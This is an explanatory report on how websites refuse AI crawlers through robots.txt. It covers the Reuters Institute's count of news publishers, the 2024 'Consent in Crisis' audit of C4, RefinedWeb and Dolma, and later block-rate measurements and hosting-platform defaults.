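# How websites refuse AI crawlers: "Consent in Crisis", later measurements and the IETF preference vocabulary

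## Websites begin to refuse AI crawlers in 2023, and news publishers are counted

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Search engines have long used crawlers to build their indexes, and AI companies now use them to gather text for training language models and to look up pages while a chatbot answers a question. A website can ask specific crawlers to stay away by naming them in robots.txt, a public text file whose instructions crawlers follow voluntarily. In August 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its crawler's name and the robots.txt lines for refusing it, and within months hundreds of thousands of sites had written rules for it. Anyone can read these files, and the Internet Archive keeps old copies, so researchers have counted the refusals. The counts are relevant to work at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet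 protocols and has a working group drafting a common vocabulary for sites' preferences about AI.

### How robots.txt works

Martijn Koster defined the convention in 1994. It stayed informal until September 2022, when the IETF published *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), or RFC 9309, as a Proposed Standard.

The file sits at the top of a site, at an address such as example.com/robots.txt, and consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more user-agent lines, which name the crawlers it addresses, and goes on with Allow and Disallow rules for paths on the site. An imaginary newspaper might publish this:

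```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /archive/
```

The asterisk is a wildcard, and its group applies to every crawler that has no group of its own. Googlebot, Google's search crawler, has none, so it may fetch everything here except the drafts. "Disallow: /" matches every path on the site, so the GPTBot group is a full block. When two rules match the same path, the longer one applies, so CCBot may fetch only the press pages. A crawler with its own group ignores the wildcard group, so OAI-SearchBot, in the last group, must stay out of the archive but may fetch the drafts, which the newspaper may not have intended.

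If no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the page, so a site has to know a crawler's name to refuse that crawler alone. A site can refuse crawlers without naming them only by using the wildcard, which most sites use for something milder than a full block. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found at least one wildcard rule in 97.4% of the robots.txt files collected in July 2025 by the HTTP Archive, a monthly record of millions of websites.

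Crawlers choose their own names, and robots.txt cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and a site that needs real control has to use something like a password. The rules also cover only fetching. The newspaper cannot use Allow and Disallow to let a crawler index an article but forbid training a model on it, and its rules don't apply to copies of the article on other sites. A new rule also doesn't affect data that has already been collected. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and ITPro's *OpenAI quietly unveils GPTBot dedicated web crawler* pointed out that it was built on data already in OpenAI's training sets.

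### The names a site can refuse

AI companies fetch pages for different purposes, and some use a different crawler name for each. OpenAI describes GPTBot as its training crawler, which gathers pages that may be used to train its models. OAI-SearchBot finds pages that ChatGPT can show as search results, and ChatGPT-User visits a page when a user's question calls for it. A site can set separate robots.txt rules for each name, though OpenAI says these rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person triggered the request. Until 9 December 2025, OpenAI's documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the agents that robots.txt governed, according to PPC Land. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search.

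CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web and gives the resulting archive to anyone who wants it. OpenAI, Google and others use the archive as part of their training data, as Goodwin (2023) noted in *26% of the top 100 websites are now blocking GPTBot*. If a publisher blocks GPTBot but not CCBot, OpenAI can still get its pages through the archive. In September 2023, 242 of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked GPTBot. Only 109 of those also blocked CCBot, so the other 133, more than half, still let Common Crawl in.

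No program called Google-Extended visits websites, although lists of AI crawlers routinely include the name. Google explains in its crawler documentation that its existing crawlers do the fetching and that the name serves only "in a control capacity". If a site disallows Google-Extended, Googlebot will still fetch the same pages, but Google may not use them to improve its Gemini models. Because robots.txt was built to control fetching, this restriction on use works only because Google has promised to interpret the name that way.

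Google said that disallowing Google-Extended would not keep a site's content out of the AI-written summaries it was then testing above its search results. Marina Adami reported this in November 2023 in the Reuters Institute's *How ChatGPT's responses change as top news sites from five countries block it*.

### August to December 2023

OpenAI published instructions for blocking its crawler, GPTBot, on 7 August 2023, and Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI's ChatGPT New Web Crawler* (2023) reported them the same morning. On 28 September, Google introduced Google-Extended, which let publishers manage whether their sites helped improve Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini (Romain, *An update on web publisher controls*, 2023).

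Websites soon began to block OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. The New York Times, Reuters and CNN were among the first, according to Axios' *Major websites are blocking AI crawlers from accessing their content* (2023). In the HTTP Archive's data, Calvano found that the number of sites with rules for GPTBot rose from zero to almost 125,000 in August, then to 299,000 a month later and 578,000 by November. These counts include any rule that mentions GPTBot, even one that allows it. Some rules may not reflect a decision by the site's owner, because hosting and security companies such as Squarespace and Cloudflare appear to add AI crawlers to their customers' files automatically.

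Still, the sites were reacting specifically to AI. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reconstructed sites' robots.txt files from Common Crawl's archive. It found that the share of sites blocking Googlebot stayed flat from 2023 to 2025, while the share blocking GPTBot rose from the summer it was announced.

The earliest running tally came from Originality.ai, a company that sells AI and plagiarism detectors and tracks the world's 1,000 most visited websites. Axios reported its finding that 9.1% of these sites blocked GPTBot on 22 August and 12% a week later. By the September update that Goodwin described, the share was at least 24%, and it could have been as high as 31% because 67 of the 1,000 robots.txt files had not been checked. One site, Foursquare, had already removed its block on GPTBot.

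### The Reuters Institute count

News publishers had more reason than most to care about AI crawlers. A Washington Post analysis found that news and media sites supplied 13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in C4, a Google dataset that developers have used to train language models. Some publishers wanted payment for the use of their work. Others worried that chatbots would attribute errors to them or keep readers from clicking through to their sites, and a few were content to be included. Richard Fletcher, director of research at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, measured how many publishers had refused AI crawlers and released the result as a short factsheet on 22 February 2024 (Fletcher 2024).

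Fletcher took the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries from the institute's *Digital News Report 2023*. The countries were the UK, Germany, Spain, Poland, Denmark, Norway, the US, Mexico, Brazil and India. Some of the 150 entries were foreign titles or aggregators such as MSN, and the Indian list covers only English speakers. A program collected the sites' robots.txt files from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages, for every available day of 2023. Many archived copies were missing or out of date, so Fletcher used each site's most common file in a month to represent that month. A site counted as blocking OpenAI if it blocked GPTBot, ChatGPT-User or all crawlers, and as blocking Google's AI if it blocked Google-Extended or all crawlers.

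By the end of 2023, 48% of the sites were blocking OpenAI and 24% were blocking Google. The "around half" that the factsheet's closing summary gives for both companies is right only for OpenAI. In the US, 79% of sites blocked OpenAI, compared with 20% in both Mexico and Poland. The share blocking Google ranged from 60% in Germany to 7% in both Poland and Spain.

Print and broadcast publishers refused more often than outlets that began online. Among print titles, 57% blocked OpenAI and 32% blocked Google. The shares were 48% and 19% for broadcasters, and 31% and 17% for outlets that began online. Larger outlets were a little more likely to refuse, mainly in Google's case. Of the outlets that reached at least a fifth of the online public, 32% blocked Google, compared with 22% of those that reached less than a tenth.

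Of the roughly 36 sites that blocked Google, all but one (97%) also blocked OpenAI. No site that blocked either company reversed its decision during the year.

With 15 sites per country, a single site is worth almost seven percentage points. Poland's 20% is three sites. The American 79% is 11 out of 14, because the archive had no December file for the Washington Post. Goodwin lists the Post among the sites blocking GPTBot in September, and adding it would give 12 out of 15, or 80%. A difference of ten points between two countries might reflect the choices of one or two sites, but the gap between the US and Poland is too wide to be explained that way.

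Counting wildcard blocks is a more serious problem, since some of them had nothing to do with AI. According to the Reuters Institute factsheet, a few sites had long blocked all crawlers, so the line for Google starts above zero in some countries, before Google-Extended existed. Fletcher found no sign that any leading Polish site responded to Google's announcement, so the 7% counted as blocking Google in Poland, which is one site, must be an old wildcard block. Under the same counting rule, that site is also one of the three Polish sites "blocking OpenAI".

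Dow Jones began disallowing all bots by default on its consumer news sites in May 2026, as Deck (2026) reported in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*. This wildcard rule was a deliberate response to AI traffic, but the Journal's robots.txt file makes exceptions for more than 60 bots. Three of these are for OpenAI's bots, because the paper's owner has a licensing deal with the company. A count that considered only the wildcard rule would wrongly record the Journal as refusing OpenAI.

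Fletcher's rule also doesn't distinguish between blocking crawlers for training and for retrieval. In the autumn of 2023, Adami found that the Guardian, CNN, the New York Times and MailOnline blocked GPTBot, the training crawler, but not ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for users. The BBC blocked both. All five would count as blocking OpenAI. Although the 48% is good evidence of how many leading sites blocked at least one OpenAI crawler, it is therefore poor evidence of how many objected to ChatGPT reading an article on a user's behalf.

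Files missing from the archive mostly affect the trend lines. Mexico's line dips where they are missing, though no site there had unblocked a crawler. Taking one file per month also hides short reversals, so "no site unblocked" means that no site did so for long enough to appear in the monthly files.

### Why fewer sites refused Google

Fletcher offers three possible reasons for the gap between 48% and 24%, without choosing among them: ChatGPT was better known than Google's chatbot, OpenAI's crawler came out first, or publishers feared that blocking Google's AI would hurt their place in Google's search results.

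Release order looks like the weakest full explanation for why more news sites block GPTBot than Google-Extended. GPTBot's seven-week head start could have mattered in December 2023, but in a later count of UK and US news sites, reported by Search Engine Journal, 62% still blocked GPTBot and 46% blocked Google-Extended. Some independent evidence supports the idea that publishers feared blocking Google-Extended would hurt them in search. When Google renamed Bard to Gemini in its documentation, it added a sentence stating that Google-Extended does not affect a site's inclusion or ranking in Search. The changelog, quoted by Montti, gives "publisher feedback" as the reason, which suggests that publishers had been asking about this.

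A fourth possible explanation, which the factsheet omits, is that disallowing Google-Extended did not remove a site from Google's AI summaries in search, so a publisher worried about those summaries gained little by it. None of these explanations fits Germany well, where 60% of sites blocked each company even though ChatGPT was just as famous there and Google just as important for traffic. Each figure is based on only nine sites, so the match may be due to chance.

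### Other counts from the same months

The journalist Ben Welsh ran a larger survey of news publishers, with automatic checks of their files every day. An early tally, quoted in *Who blocks OpenAI?*, had 392 of 1,119 publishers (35.0%) blocking GPTBot. A later one, in beSpacific's *Who blocks OpenAI, Google AI and Common Crawl?*, had 546 of 1,149 (47.5%) blocking at least one of the three organisations in its title. The Reuters Institute factsheet gives both Welsh's and Originality.ai's figures as they stood when Fletcher was writing, which allows a rough comparison:

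| Count | Sites | Block OpenAI | Block Google's AI | Block Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fletcher, end of 2023 | 15 top news sites in each of ten countries | 48% | 24% | – |
| Welsh, early 2024 | 1,156 news publishers, about 75% of them American | about 50% | about 40% | about 40% |
| Originality.ai, early 2024 | 1,000 most popular sites of any kind | about a third | about a tenth | about a fifth |

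News sites refused more often than popular sites in general, as one would expect, since a shop has little reason to keep chatbots from using its pages. Fletcher and Welsh found similar rates for OpenAI partly by chance. Welsh's publishers are mostly American, and Fletcher found that 79% of leading American sites refused OpenAI, far above Welsh's 50%. This is probably because Welsh's list includes many publishers besides the big national brands, so the 79% does not represent the American press as a whole. The gap between OpenAI and Google is also much narrower in Welsh's sample, which is another reason to be cautious about any single explanation for that gap.

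The Reuters Institute appears not to have repeated its count since 2023. Fletcher concluded from the count that newer models were less likely to learn from newspapers and magazines, and that it would be harder for chatbots to retrieve their reporting.

Adami made an early, informal check of retrieval by asking ChatGPT for the latest headlines from 24 leading news brands in five countries, and got full answers for 11. ChatGPT easily retrieved headlines from most of the sites that admitted OpenAI's crawlers. But South Africa's News24 had started blocking GPTBot on 21 August, and ChatGPT was still giving its headlines on 18 October. It did not report restrictions on the site until 2 November. For some other outlets that had blocks in place, it found the news on aggregators or in search results, which the outlet's own robots.txt does not control. As for training, a small newspaper counts the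 same as a vast archive in a tally of websites, so the tally does not show how much text the refusals covered. An audit of the datasets themselves estimated that amount in 2024.

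## An audit in 2024 of the websites behind three training datasets

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research collective, published the audit in July 2024. The collective has more than 50 contributors in 15 countries, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI Training Can Undermine the Open Web*. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) traced the text in three public datasets used to train language models back to its source websites, and estimated how much of it came from sites that had come to refuse AI crawlers. A revised version appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. Both versions describe the web up to April 2024.

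### The datasets and the samples

C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma consist of text filtered from Common Crawl's archive. C4, the Google dataset, uses a crawl from April 2019 and covers 15.9 million web domains. RefinedWeb, made for the Falcon language models, uses crawls from 2008 to February 2023 and covers 33.2 million. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses crawls from May 2020 to June 2023 and covers 45.2 million. The makers of all three filtered out duplicates, low-quality pages and personal information.

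Longpre and colleagues examined about 14,000 of these domains. For the head sample, they took the top 2,000 domains by number of tokens from each dataset. The three lists overlap, so together they contain about 3,950 domains. For the random sample, they drew 10,000 domains from the 10.1 million that appear in all three datasets. A site that passed three sets of filters is probably better known or better written than most, so the random sample may not represent the most obscure sites.

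Annotators visited every site in the head sample and 2,000 of the random ones. They recorded what kind of site each was, whether it had a paywall or advertisements, and where its terms of service were. On average, half of a dataset's top 2,000 domains were news sites or periodicals, compared with 5% of the random sample, and a quarter had paywalls, compared with under 2% of the random sample.

### Reading the robots.txt files and the terms

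For each site, the researchers used the Wayback Machine to collect monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service, covering January 2016 to April 2024. They left out sites for which the archive had no copies. The archive visits less popular sites less often, so changes on those sites are harder to date.

They followed the crawlers of seven organisations: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. The last two are archives that AI developers have drawn on. For each crawler, they placed a site's robots.txt on a seven-step scale:

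1. The site has no robots.txt file.
2. The file allows everything.
3. The file only points to a sitemap, a list of the site's pages that helps search engines.
4. The file also asks crawlers to slow down.
5. The file closes off search results or similar pages.
6. The file closes off particular directories.
7. The file is a full block.

Terms of service are legal prose, so the researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer three questions about each document: whether it forbade crawling, AI use or both; whether it allowed commercial use; and whether it banned competing services or redistribution. To check the answers, they labelled the terms of 100 sites by hand for each question. GPT-4o scored 0.89 on crawling and AI, 0.85 on commercial use and 0.92 on competing services, where 1 is perfect agreement.

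These scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers had revised their instructions to GPT-4o until it did well on the same hand-labelled documents used to test it. The documents also came from the random sample, but restrictive terms are about three times as common among the largest sites.

### Why 5% and 28% are both right

The audit mainly measures restricted tokens, the share of a dataset's tokens that comes from sites that fully block at least one of the seven organisations' crawlers. Partial blocks don't count, even when a site leaves only its press pages open. For terms of service, the audit measures the share of tokens from sites whose terms rule out crawling or AI use.

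By April 2024, according to the abstract, at least 5% of all tokens in C4 were restricted, and at least 28% of those in C4's head, meaning its 2,000 largest domains. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the head of a dataset holds 10% of its tokens and 28% of those are restricted, while the remaining sites hold 90% of the tokens and 3% of those are restricted. The restricted share of the whole dataset is then:

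0.10 × 28% + 0.90 × 3% = 2.8% + 2.7% = 5.5%

The high rate in the head has little effect on the total because most of the text comes from millions of small sites that rarely block crawlers. Longpre and colleagues counted the head directly and estimated the rest from the random sample. Their estimated totals were 5.0% for C4, 5.6% for Dolma and 6.6% for RefinedWeb, with margins of error between 1.5 and 2.3 percentage points.

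These are shares of tokens, not of websites. 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable* confused the two when it reported that about 5% of the 14,000 sites had changed their robots.txt to block AI. Counted by site, the rates were 26.5% in the top 2,000 and 3.4% in the random sample, or roughly 10% of the 14,000. The 10% figure means little because it depends on how many sites the researchers put in each sample.

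### What had changed by April 2024

The restricted share of tokens in the three datasets rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. In the head sample, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, depending on the dataset. The increase came directly after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended. Most of it came from sites that already had milder rules in robots.txt.

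Nearly 45% of the news tokens in the head sample were restricted, up from 3% in 2023. News supplies nearly 40% of the tokens in C4's head, so the refusals that the Reuters Institute had counted by publisher covered a lot of text.

The rates differed widely between organisations. The first column of figures below gives the share of tokens in C4's head from sites that fully blocked each organisation. The second shows how often a site blocked the organisation if it blocked at least one of the others listed.

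| Organisation or crawler | Tokens in C4's head from sites that block it | Blocked if at least one other is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% | 91.5% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% | 83.4% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% | 83.4% |
| Google's AI control (Google-Extended) | 9.8% | 72.0% |
| Older Anthropic names | 6.0% | 61.6% |
| Cohere | 4.9% | 52.3% |
| Meta | 4.1% | 52.2% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% | 32.3% |
| Google Search | 1.0% | 17.1% |

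Anthropic and Common Crawl have identical figures, probably because the researchers counted a block on Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, as a refusal of both. Anthropic's policy at the time was to honour blocks on CCBot as well as on its own crawler, ClaudeBot. Few sites had named ClaudeBot by then.

"Restricted" is a loose term for the 28%, because it covers any site that blocks at least one of the seven organisations. A developer that obeys robots.txt loses only the sites that block its own crawler. In the table, that loss is about a quarter of the tokens in C4's head for OpenAI and about 4% for Meta. The figures also don't separate training from retrieval, because OpenAI at the time treated a block on either GPTBot or ChatGPT-User as a block on both.

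Because the count includes the archives, a site that blocked the Internet Archive years ago for reasons unrelated to AI still counts as restricted. But blocks that old were already in the April 2023 figure of under 3%, so they can't account for the rise.

The crawls behind the three datasets ended before OpenAI announced GPTBot, so the 5% is better read as an estimate of what a crawler that obeys the restrictions would miss if it went back to the same sites for new text. The estimate doesn't cover sites that have started since the crawls. Longpre and colleagues leave open whether new restrictions should also apply to copies made earlier.

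Terms of service restricted far more text than robots.txt did. About 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms ruled out crawling or AI use, and the share was somewhat higher for the other two datasets. These estimates are much less certain than those for robots.txt, with margins of error of 15 percentage points for C4 and 30 for RefinedWeb. Most of the restrictions had little to do with the reaction to AI. Terms against crawling were already common, and terms that mention generative AI became widespread only in 2024. Most crawlers can't read terms of service and don't follow them, though a site might later rely on them in court.

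### Rules that miss their target

Many sites appear to have blocked fewer crawlers than they meant to. A site that refused one of the other organisations also refused OpenAI in 91.5% of cases, but Meta in only 52.2% (second column of the table). Only 17.1% also refused Google Search, because sites want visitors from search. It's harder to see why a site would object to OpenAI but not to Meta. Longpre and colleagues think that many owners hadn't heard of the smaller developers' crawlers or couldn't keep their lists up to date. Some of the gaps must be deliberate, though, since sites such as Reddit have signed deals that let in particular companies while others stay out, as 404 Media pointed out.

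In the clearest case of a misdirected rule, 4.5% of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web" but not ClaudeBot, the crawler that Anthropic documented. Anthropic told the researchers that the other two names were not its own. The sites with this mistake included Reuters and the Condé Nast magazines, according to 404 Media's *Websites are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (2024).

Anthropic then told 404 Media that both names belonged to crawlers it had retired. The operator of Dark Visitors, a service that tracks crawlers, had seen Claude-Web on a test site as late as 12 July 2024. So the names were real, although the audit had suggested they might be invented. On 30 July, Anthropic said that ClaudeBot would honour existing blocks on the old names. The sites' rules should have worked from then on, but only because Anthropic chose to apply them to ClaudeBot. Anthropic now lists three robots,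 for model development, search and fetching pages at a user's request, so a blocklist copied in 2024 may already be incomplete again.

Copying explains much of this. Software developers told 404 Media that site owners paste in lists of crawlers without checking whether each one exists. The Wall Street Journal and other News Corp sites, for example, blocked "Perplexity-ai", but the AI search company Perplexity calls its crawler PerplexityBot. A useless line is harmless in itself, but the owner may believe that it has kept a company out. Copying also makes a block weaker evidence of what the owner wants, since someone who pastes in forty names has probably not formed a view on each.

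Sites' robots.txt files were also often inconsistent with their terms of service. The researchers compared the two for C4's head. The table below groups their eight categories of terms into three. Each figure is a share of all the tokens in C4's head, so the nine cells add up to 100% apart from rounding.

| robots.txt | Terms forbid crawling or AI | Terms set other limits | No restriction in terms |
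|---|---|---|---|
| Full block | 11.3% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Partial restrictions | 13.4% | 8.7% | 14.0% |
| No restrictions | 35.1% | 2.4% | 5.6% |

Longpre and colleagues highlight two of the mismatches. The first is the 35.1% of sites that forbid crawling in their terms but presumably have a robots.txt file that doesn't restrict AI crawlers, since the row is labelled "None" under robots.txt restrictions. They describe these sites as having "no robots.txt file", which can't be right because they also found that by 2024 almost none of C4's head lacked one. The second is the 20.3% of sites (6.3% plus 14.0%) that they describe as having a restrictive robots.txt but no terms of service. This more likely means that the sites have no restriction in their terms.

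The 35.1% is a problem for anyone trying to follow a site's wishes, because a crawler that reads only robots.txt would miss the objections in these sites' terms. Some of the sites may have intended this, since a company can welcome Google's crawler and still keep a clause to use against scrapers it dislikes. The 20.3% is weaker evidence of conflict. More than two-thirds of it comes from partial restrictions, and closing a site's search pages to crawlers isn't necessarily a statement about AI. Only the 6.3% with a full block is a clear case of a refusal in robots.txt that is missing from the terms.

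Even a consistent refusal may not express the wishes of the people who wrote the text. Administrators control robots.txt and the terms, but on a forum or social network the users usually hold the copyright in their posts. Longpre told 404 Media that some administrators were protecting their livelihoods and others wanted to sell their data. "Consent in Crisis" makes "no assertion" that sites without restrictions had consented to the use of their text.

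### The forecast for April 2025

Longpre and colleagues also expected restrictions to grow by April 2025. They forecast that the share of tokens restricted through robots.txt would rise by 2–4 percentage points across all tokens and by 7–11 points in the head sample. For terms of service, they forecast a rise of 6–10 points across the full datasets. Added to the 2024 level, the robots.txt forecast for all tokens comes to roughly 7–11%.

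The method, called SARIMA, predicts the next value in a series from its recent values, the errors of recent predictions and any pattern that repeats at regular intervals, here every six months. It does not account for why sites block crawlers. "Consent in Crisis" calls it "a very strong assumption" that nothing from outside will disturb the trend, and says lawsuits and changes in company practice could do so.

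A more basic reason for caution about the forecast is that nearly all the growth in restrictions came in the last nine of the series' 100 months, after a single event, the announcement of GPTBot. Restrictions hardly changed in most of the earlier months. Nine months are too few to show whether the rise would continue or whether most site owners who cared had already acted. The six-month pattern doesn't help either, because the model's estimate of how much each value depends on the one six months earlier was statistically indistinguishable from zero for all three datasets. The forecast is best read as showing what would happen if sites kept adding blocks at a similar pace.

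### Archives, researchers and a different kind of rule

Blocks aimed at AI companies also keep out others. Some sites used the wildcard to refuse every crawler instead of listing AI crawlers one by one. Others blocked Common Crawl or the Internet Archive so that AI developers couldn't get their pages through them. But more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, and many have nothing to do with training commercial models. Longpre adds in *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone* that web security, accessibility tools and historical archives also depend on crawlers.

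According to Tech Policy Press' *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment*, the New York Times and several Danish media organisations blocked Common Crawl's crawler and also demanded that Common Crawl remove their pages from past crawls, which it planned to do. Such removals affect historians and linguists as much as AI companies.

Sites may also block academic crawlers unintentionally. About 9% of the tokens in C4's head came from sites whose terms allow only non-commercial use, and most of those sites had full or partial restrictions in robots.txt. A site's operator can't use robots.txt to allow a university's crawler and block a company's without knowing the name of the university's crawler.

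Open Future's *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a response from a European policy organisation, argued that the restrictions would harm research less in Europe, where copyright law has a mandatory exception for research that contracts and technical measures can't override. The exception is less useful to researchers who rely on Common Crawl than to those who can collect pages directly, because the archive may no longer have the pages they need. Open Future agreed that blanket restrictions would harm search and web archiving.

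Large companies can also get around the blocks by paying for licences. Longpre told 404 Media that a gap was already opening between companies that could license data and everyone else. If that continues, refusals that publishers intended for the biggest AI developers could affect small companies and academics most.

"Consent in Crisis" proposes letting sites control how others use their pages instead of who may fetch them. A site could then allow crawling only for search, only for non-commercial AI, or only for AI that credits its sources. It could also set a time limit, so that a newspaper could withhold recent articles and release older ones. Owners would not have to track crawler names, and robots.txt could match their terms of service more closely. Compliance would be harder to check, however. A site can tell from its server logs that GPTBot fetched a page despite a block, but not whether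 a company that fetched the page for search later trained a model on it.

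## Later measurements of how widely AI crawlers are blocked and whether they obey

The audit's data end in April 2024. Researchers have since counted blocks on much larger and more varied sets of websites, and their figures run from under 1% to 79%. Others have set up test sites to see which crawlers obey.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, by Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti, has one of the broadest counts. It covers the million websites that Chrome users visited most in August 2025, using robots.txt files downloaded in September. Of these sites, 10.6% fully blocked GPTBot, 9.1% fully blocked ClaudeBot and 8.9% fully blocked Google-Extended. Fewer sites, 6.5%, fully blocked ChatGPT-User, which is used for retrieval. About 4% fully blocked Googlebot too, so some of these sites probably refuse crawlers in general rather than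 AI in particular.

More popular sites were more likely to refuse GPTBot, with 25.2% of the top thousand doing so compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000. The share also varied by subject, from 4% of shopping sites to over 14% of the sites in the top million that Cloudflare classes as news or politics. The same paper's higher figure for news outlets, 34.2%, comes from a separate list of 3,668 outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades news sources for political leaning and accuracy.

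Blocking rates are higher still among well-known news sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* that 60.0% of the 3,179 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable fully blocked at least one of 63 AI crawlers. In January 2026 the PR platform Buzzstream checked almost 100 of the biggest British and American news sites and found that 79% blocked at least one training crawler and 71% blocked retrieval crawlers (Tobitt, 2026, *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training bots*). Two years earlier, Press Gazette found that 61 of 106 such sites (58%) blocked at least one AI crawler.

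Both Buzzstream and the top-million study treat Claude-Web as a crawler that fetches pages for users, though Anthropic had disowned the name in 2024. According to Calvano, the names Anthropic advertised in August 2025 were ClaudeBot, Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot. So the finding that 6.1% of top-million sites blocked Claude-Web mostly reflects old blocklists, not how many sites refuse Anthropic's current retrieval crawlers. Buzzstream's 71% is probably less affected, because Buzzstream also looked for three other names.

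The lowest figures come from ordinary websites. Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) covers about 3.4 million reachable sites, crawled in October 2026 from the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains that Common Crawl had recorded. The share that refused AI training, in robots.txt or through another signal, ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Among the 131 German sites that rank in the world's top 10,000, it was 31.3%.

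Even these low figures are partly an undercount. Common Crawl rarely records sites that block its crawler, CCBot, so a list of domains from its archive leaves out some of the sites that refuse AI crawlers. Slovakia publishes its full register of domains, so Lawenda could draw 10,000 at random. Of the reachable ones, 4.30% refused AI training, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. The 2024 audit also drew its sites from Common Crawl data, but those crawls ended before most of the blocking began, so its undercount should be smaller.

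| Count | Date | Sample and unit | What counts as refusing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawenda | October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five countries | Any refusal of AI training | 0.7–3.8% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | All tokens in C4 | Full block on at least one of seven organisations | 5% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | One million most visited sites | Full block on GPTBot | 10.6% |
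| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Tokens from C4's 2,000 largest domains | Full block on at least one of seven organisations | 28% |
| Fletcher | End of 2023 | 150 leading news sites in ten countries | Block on GPTBot, ChatGPT-User or all crawlers | 48% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | May 2025 | 3,179 reputable news sites | Full block on at least one of 63 AI crawlers | 60% |
| Tobitt | January 2026 | Almost 100 top UK and US news sites | Block on at least one of six training crawlers | 79% |

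The measured rate of blocking depends most on which sites are sampled, and less on which crawlers are checked. Among the reputable news sites, 52.5% blocked GPTBot, and checking for 62 more crawlers raised the share of sites blocking at least one by fewer than eight percentage points.

### The forecast for April 2025

Nobody appears to have published a new audit of the 14,000 domains from 2024, so the accompanying forecast has not been tested directly. The forecast was that restricted tokens would rise by 2–4 percentage points overall and by 7–11 points in the head sample. Later counts provide some indirect evidence, most of which suggests slower growth.

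*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,455 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular from October 2022 to October 2024. Among the largest sites, the share that fully blocked at least one AI crawler levelled off at 12–14% and then dipped slightly. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their rules against GPTBot. Many belonged to companies that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Stack Exchange. Liu and colleagues note that the 2024 audit had predicted a steady rise instead.

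News sites show a similar plateau. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used the Internet Archive to reconstruct the robots.txt files of their reputable outlets at six dates. The share fully blocking GPTBot was 52.8% in May 2024 and 52.5% a year later, while the share blocking ClaudeBot rose from 6.5% to 42.2%. Publishers that already refused OpenAI's crawler were evidently adding others to their lists. This affects Anthropic but doesn't change the audit's measure, because these sites already counted as restricted.

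Some evidence points to a larger rise. Liu and colleagues found a second, smaller increase in restrictions after August 2024, around the time the EU's AI Act came into force. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sampled pre-2024 text from FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational text filtered from Common Crawl, and found that over 20% of the tokens came from pages that CCBot could no longer fetch in August 2025. That is more than the audit's share for CCBot, but the audit used other datasets and counted only full blocks, so the difference doesn't measure growth. A rise near or below the bottom of the forecast range still seems most likely, but this is only a guess, because most of these measurements count sites, and a few very large sites can greatly change the share of tokens.

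### Hosting companies set many of the rules

Lawenda also tried to establish who had written each refusal by comparing robots.txt files with the templates that hosting companies and shop platforms use. Platform defaults accounted for 78% of refusals in the Czech Republic and 71% in Slovakia, compared with 15–20% in the other three countries. Nearly all of the Czech and Slovak defaults came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. In August or September 2026, Shoptet began adding a line to its customers' files that allows search and refuses AI training, and about 60% of its Czech shops now have it. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech refusal rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

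Few site owners use settings that they have to switch on themselves. Only 0.19% of live Squarespace sites in the five countries used the company's option to refuse AI crawlers, and at most 2.1% of sites served through Cloudflare used its ready-made robots.txt. Lawenda calls a refusal that a platform sets for its users "delegated consent". It is still unsettled whether such a refusal legally counts as the copyright holder's own decision.

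Site owners who do nothing to block AI crawlers may still object to them. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online. More than 97% wanted a way to keep crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of the 38 who had heard of it and kept a personal website, 27 hadn't used it, most often because they didn't know how. The sample probably leans towards artists who were already worried, since the researchers recruited through artists' networks and 83% of respondents had taken some step against AI.

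The researchers also studied 1,182 artists' websites. Most of the popular hosting services didn't let customers refuse AI crawlers in robots.txt. Squarespace offered a single button to refuse them, which 17% of the artists there had used. The paid version of Wix let customers edit the file directly, but none of the artists using it had done so. Carbonmade, a smaller service, blocked GPTBot and CCBot for all its customers.

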